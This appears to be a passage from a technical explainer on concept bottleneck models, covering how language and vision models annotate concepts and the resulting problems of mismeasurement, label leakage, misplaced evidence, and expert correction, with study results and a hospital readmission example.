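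To find out whether the prior is biased, the hospital needs an outcome that doesn't depend on its past decisions. Nurses could assess the needs of a random sample of patients from every district, without seeing what care each patient had received. If the district makes no difference to those assessments, its coefficient will be near zero, and the language model's guess of −0.3 will fail the comparison it passed on the old records.

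## Sound concepts that are measured wrongly

A concept can be true, relevant and stable from one hospital to the next, and still mislead because its score doesn't accurately measure what its name describes. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients smoke, and that 40 per cent of smokers and 20 per cent of the others return to hospital. A language model reading the notes finds 160 of the smokers and wrongly marks 80 non-smokers as smokers, perhaps because it misreads "denies smoking". Of the 240 patients it marks, 33 per cent return, compared with 21 per cent of the other 760. The difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12, so the hospital would underestimate the effect of smoking.

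Besides giving wrong values, a language model can infer the right value from the wrong evidence. It might correctly label a patient as a smoker because the note mentions emphysema, a lung disease that smoking often causes, and then wrongly label a patient with emphysema who has never smoked. A score can also mix several concepts, as when a smoking score rises whenever a note mentions drinking. Comparing the model's values with an expert's exposes wrong values but can miss the other two problems.

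### Expert concept lists with machine annotation

Debole and colleagues separated annotation errors from bad proposals by using the concept lists that came with three image datasets, so that no language model chose the concepts. The first dataset has computer-drawn shapes, with 42 concepts such as "red object", and the task is to spot a red pill. The second has photos of celebrities, with 39 concepts such as "goatee", and the task is to predict the person's sex. The third has the 200 bird species, with 112 concepts. They annotated the images with CLIP, LLaVA and Grounding DINO, a detector that draws a box around whatever a phrase describes.

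The quality of the annotations varied greatly between datasets. On birds, 97 per cent of Grounding DINO's positive answers were right (its precision), and it found 90 per cent of the true cases (its recall). On faces, the best annotator was LLaVA, with 69 per cent precision and 67 per cent recall. On the drawn shapes, CLIP did best with only 32 per cent precision and 30 per cent recall, and LLaVA's 13 per cent precision was about what random answers would give. The models surely learned the concepts red and round in training, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the drawings were too unlike the training photos.

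The bird figures may overstate how well LLaVA identifies attributes in images. The prompt named the species before asking about each attribute, and the usual reference labels for these 112 attributes are the same for every bird of a species. LLaVA could therefore have answered some questions from knowledge of the species rather than from the image.

Debole and colleagues then trained concept bottleneck models on the annotations and evaluated them with several measures, including the F1 score and the concept AUC. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, which is 1 for perfect predictions. The concept AUC measures how well each score detects its own concept, as an AUC averaged over all concepts.

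Their leakage measure sorts the concepts by how strongly their correct values correlate with the label, weakest first. It predicts the label from the first concept, then from the first two, and so on, once with the correct values and once with the model's scores. Suppose the F1 scores from using one, two and three concepts are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 with the correct values, and 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9 with the model's scores. The gaps are 0.3, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.18. The largest possible average is 0.33, so leakage is 0.18/0.33 = 0.55.

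Disentanglement measures whether each score carries information about only one concept. A random forest predicts the concepts' correct values from the scores, which shows how each score's usefulness is divided among the concepts. Disentanglement is 1 if a score is useful for only one concept and 0 if it is equally useful for all of them. For four concepts with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy of the shares is 0.94 and the maximum possible entropy is 1.39, so disentanglement is 1 − 0.94/1.39 = 0.32.

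The concept AUCs in the table come from a later paper by much of the same team, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), which didn't include LLaVA. The original study reported a concept AUC of 0.31 for the CLIP-based model on shapes, which would be far worse than guessing. *Concepts Worth Having* reports 0.72 for the same kind of model on the same images, so the original figures are probably on a different scale.

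| Images | Source of concept labels | Label F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Correct labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Shapes | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Shapes | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Shapes | LLaVA | 0.54 | – | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Faces | People | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Faces | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
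| Faces | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Faces | LLaVA | 0.95 | – | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| Birds | People | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Birds | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Birds | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Birds | LLaVA | 0.66 | – | 0.02 | 0.27 |

Label accuracy and concept quality were not strongly correlated. On faces, every model trained on machine annotations had much worse concepts than the model trained on human annotations, but predicted the label at least as well. On birds, the CLIP-based model predicted the label almost as well as the model trained on human annotations, but its concept scores were on average slightly worse than guessing. Its image network had already learned to classify these species, so the scores could encode the species without measuring the concepts they were named after.

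LLaVA's leakage on faces was almost the maximum, probably because its prompt stated the person's sex, which was the label, before asking about each concept. "Goatee" and "wearing lipstick" had some of its most mixed scores. A hospital would make the same mistake if it asked a language model about a patient's smoking and included the patient's later readmission in the prompt.

In the journal version of the study, Debole and colleagues warn that a model with poor label predictions will naturally show little leakage, as Grounding DINO did on shapes, so low leakage is not always a good sign. The measure can also miss leakage on birds, because the correct values of the 112 concepts are enough to identify the species. A model's scores can hardly do better, even if the information in them has nothing to do with the concepts' names.

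### Evidence in the wrong place

A model may assign a concept the right value based on the wrong part of an image. In an example from *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an existing model correctly detects the inner side of a lampshade, but uses evidence from the lamp's stem. It would probably also detect a shade if the stem had none.

Yan and colleagues locate the evidence for a concept with an attribution map, which estimates how much each part of the image raised the concept's score. They centre a window of 90 by 90 pixels on the map's highest point and count a hit if the window touches the region that annotators outlined for the concept. The trustworthiness score is the share of hits, averaged over concepts.

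The test is lenient because the window covers about a sixth of the area of an image 224 pixels wide, and a peak that misses the region can still count. If the region is a square of 45 by 45 pixels near the middle, a peak placed at random would count as a hit (135/224)² = 36 per cent of the time. Yan and colleagues therefore describe the score as an upper limit on how often the peak lies inside the region.

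Their own model, EA-CBM, scores a concept by averaging the evidence for it at 256 places in the image. It needs the outlined regions only during training, when it learns from them in three ways. It learns to match each region's appearance to the right concept, to find more evidence inside the region and less outside it, and to lower the score more when the region is blurred than when another part of the same object is blurred.

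Yan and colleagues compared it with twelve other concept models on six datasets. The last column gives the result of a single run without the three region steps.

| Images | Best rival | EA-CBM | EA-CBM without region training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 56.0% | 83.2% | 39.9% |
| Animals and vehicles | 59.5% | 89.7% | 35.6% |
| Monuments | 64.5% | 91.0% | 49.2% |
| Artificial birds | 88.2% | 99.4% | 33.2% |
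| 200 bird species | 56.2% | 98.4% | 17.8% |
| Faces | 91.3% | 99.9% | 64.8% |

The gains over the best rival range from 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points. On the 200 bird species, region training raised trustworthiness from 17.8 to 98.4 per cent. Classification accuracy stayed at about 86 per cent and the accuracy of the concept scores barely changed, so neither measure would have shown that the evidence was in the wrong place.

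Outlining regions takes a lot of work, so Yan and colleagues also trained EA-CBM with concept labels and outlines on only 5 per cent of the training images. This version still beat the best competing method on all six datasets, by 3.4 to 29.3 points, and its classification accuracy was within 1.6 points of that of the version trained with full annotations.

EA-CBM may find the right part of an image and still give the concept the wrong value, such as the wrong colour for a bird's crown. Its average precision for concepts on the 200 bird species was 32 per cent, which was low but the best of all the models tested. Even when a concept's score peaks in the right place, it may depend on other parts of the picture, because an image network can mix information from distant parts. When Yan and colleagues removed the named region, the score fell by an average of 3.26 standard deviations on one dataset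 but only 0.20 on another.

A hospital can run a similar removal test on its notes. If the language model labels a patient as a smoker, the hospital can ask it for the supporting sentence, delete that sentence and repeat the question. It can then restore the sentence, delete an unrelated one and ask again. The answer should change only when the supporting sentence is missing, though it may stay the same even then if the note mentions smoking elsewhere.

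### Statistical guarantees on annotated concepts

One repair that needs no expert labels is to filter the annotations with a statistical guarantee. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) does this with a method called ULCBM. GPT-3 lists concepts for each class, and Grounding DINO searches each image for them. ULCBM keeps a concept if the detector's confidence is at least 1 − λ. It sets λ using a fifth of the training images, which are held out for calibration.

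The choice depends on three losses. The accepted concepts should resemble the image more than other classes' concepts do, represent the full list for the class, and differ from one another. For each loss, the user sets a limit α. With N calibration images, the method takes the smallest λ for which the average loss is at most

α − (1 − α)/N.

For α = 0.2 and N = 1,000, this is 0.1992. The small deduction guarantees that the expected loss on a new image is at most 0.2, provided the image comes from the same source as the calibration images.

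On CIFAR-10, ULCBM's loss for resembling other classes was 0.68, within its limit of 0.7, while two earlier methods had losses of 0.88 and 0.99. On the bird species, ULCBM was 75.5 per cent accurate, compared with 74.4 per cent for the better of those methods. Accuracy on the worst-recognised species rose from 20 to 25 per cent, but only after Li and Huai added artificial training images for rare concepts by pasting in patches from other photos.

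The guarantee doesn't cover whether an accepted concept is present, which is what a hospital would most want to know. All three losses come from similarities between vectors, and none uses an expert's answer. They also fall or stay the same as the method accepts more concepts, so when a loss is above its limit, the method lowers the confidence it requires, which can let in more false detections. A version that used experts' answers on the calibration images could limit the error rate itself, but someone would have to supply those answers.

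### A few expert labels where they help most

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues ask experts for a small number of labels and spread them to similar images. A Gaussian process estimates each concept from labelled images with similar CLIP vectors. The influence of one image on another depends on the distance d between their vectors and is proportional to

e^(−d²/(2ρ²)),

where the method learns ρ from the data. At a distance of ρ the factor is 0.61, and at 3ρ it is 0.01. An image far from every labelled one therefore gets an uncertain estimate.

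The method starts with 40 fully labelled images and adds 60 in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. In the later rounds, it collects labels only for the concepts with the most uncertain predictions. The table gives concept AUCs with CLIP's vectors. The last two columns are for ordinary concept bottleneck models, the first trained on the same number of labelled images and the second on the whole training set.

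| Images | Share labelled | Best machine-annotated model | Gaussian process | Ordinary model, same share | Ordinary model, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.71% | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Faces | 1.4% | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Birds | 7.0% | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

On three of the four datasets, a few hundred expert labels worked far better than machine annotations of every image. Most of that benefit came from the labels, since an ordinary model trained on 340 images did nearly as well as the Gaussian process on shapes and faces, though the Gaussian process added more on skin lesions and birds. Its probabilities were also much better calibrated, with an error of 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.14 to 0.89 for the machine-annotated models, so users can tell which scores to doubt. Choosing the concepts by uncertainty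 helped further, but the method outperformed the competing methods even when concepts were chosen at random.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

On real data, a poor result may be due to a missing concept, bad annotation or the design of the model, and it is hard to tell which. Skirzyński and colleagues solved this by generating data from rules they had written. One of their benchmarks contains drawings of two types of robot, and a known formula determines the type from body parts such as feet and knees. A conventional neural network classified 88 per cent of the robots correctly.

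They then gave concept bottleneck models different lists and labels, and measured accuracy before and after replacing uncertain concept scores with the true values:

| Concepts | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| True list, correct labels | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Annotators' list, correct labels | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Annotators' list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| List written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7% | 64.1% |

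The loss between the first two rows comes from the vocabulary. The training robots had only six of the ten kinds of foot, so the annotators' list had no words for the other four. Because correction can't add concepts to the list, the model was afterwards right on only 77 per cent of robots with unfamiliar feet, compared with 92 per cent of those with familiar ones.

The third row uses the same list, so the further loss comes from the annotation. Replacing CLIP's scores with the true concept values reduced this model's accuracy almost to chance, because the replacement removes the leaked information in those scores.

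Two real datasets gave similar results. On photos of 25 bird species, correction raised the accuracy of a model trained on human annotations from 39.6 to 70.6 per cent, but lowered that of a label-free model from 84.8 to 44.5 per cent. These bird figures come from a single run. Comparing only the initial accuracies would favour the label-free model, even though an expert's corrections would make it less accurate. On skin lesions, correction raised accuracy from 69.0 to 83.8 per cent with clinicians' annotations and lowered it from 69.7 to 68.8 per cent without them.

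Some failures came from the architecture. One design, ProbCBM, represents each corrected concept by one of two learned vectors, "present" or "absent". When its detector couldn't recognise a concept, such as knees in a small drawing, the two vectors became almost identical, so giving the model the correct value had little effect.

Average annotation accuracy can also be misleading. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a small language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and each corrected about 80 per cent of the concepts properly. With the true list and with the annotators' list, the expert's corrections achieved 42 per cent of the possible gain, and the language model's only 11 per cent. The expert was equally reliable on every concept, whereas the language model was no better than chance on knees, the concept that needed correcting most often. When the researchers swapped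 only the two sets of answers about knees, the gains swapped too.

A second benchmark, based on Sudoku, shows how small errors add up when a decision requires many conditions. A solution is valid if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are correct. If each check has an independent error rate of 1 per cent, 24 per cent of boards will have at least one wrong check (1 − 0.99²⁷). At an error rate of 3 per cent, 56 per cent will. A hospital that screens patients against a long list of eligibility criteria would have the same problem.

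The benchmarks are much simpler than medicine, and Skirzyński and colleagues expect their accuracy figures to be optimistic. Their findings should carry over only to tasks with the same cause of failure.

### Whether better models will solve annotation

Debole and colleagues mention the obvious reply, waiting for better models. This has some merit because their annotators were small or old. CLIP dates from 2021, and they chose LLaVA partly for its speed. Today's frontier models would probably make far fewer mistakes about the colour of a drawn pill. *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models*, from 2026, describes LangCBM, a model that writes out the concepts it detects before a simple classifier makes the prediction. After extra training, it achieved competitive concept accuracy and high accuracy after correction, the test that label-free models failed on the robots and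 the birds.

A more capable annotator mainly reduces the number of wrong values. It can't recover smoking status from a note that never mentions it, but it may be better at guessing the status from other clues, which would make it harder to notice that the value was based on the wrong evidence. If the prompt reveals the label, a more capable annotator can also make better use of the label when assigning values.

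A good test of whether the problem is solved would compare a model with several experts on each concept, using cases too new for the model to have memorised and without showing it the label. The model should disagree with the experts no more often than they disagree with each other. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare concepts, because if 5 per cent of notes mention a concept, always answering "no" is 95 per cent accurate. Recall is hard to estimate from a random sample of 200 notes, which would contain only about ten positive cases. A model that found eight of them would have a recall of 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 49 to 94 per cent. To tell a good annotator from a poor one, the experts would need to label more notes that are likely to mention the concept.
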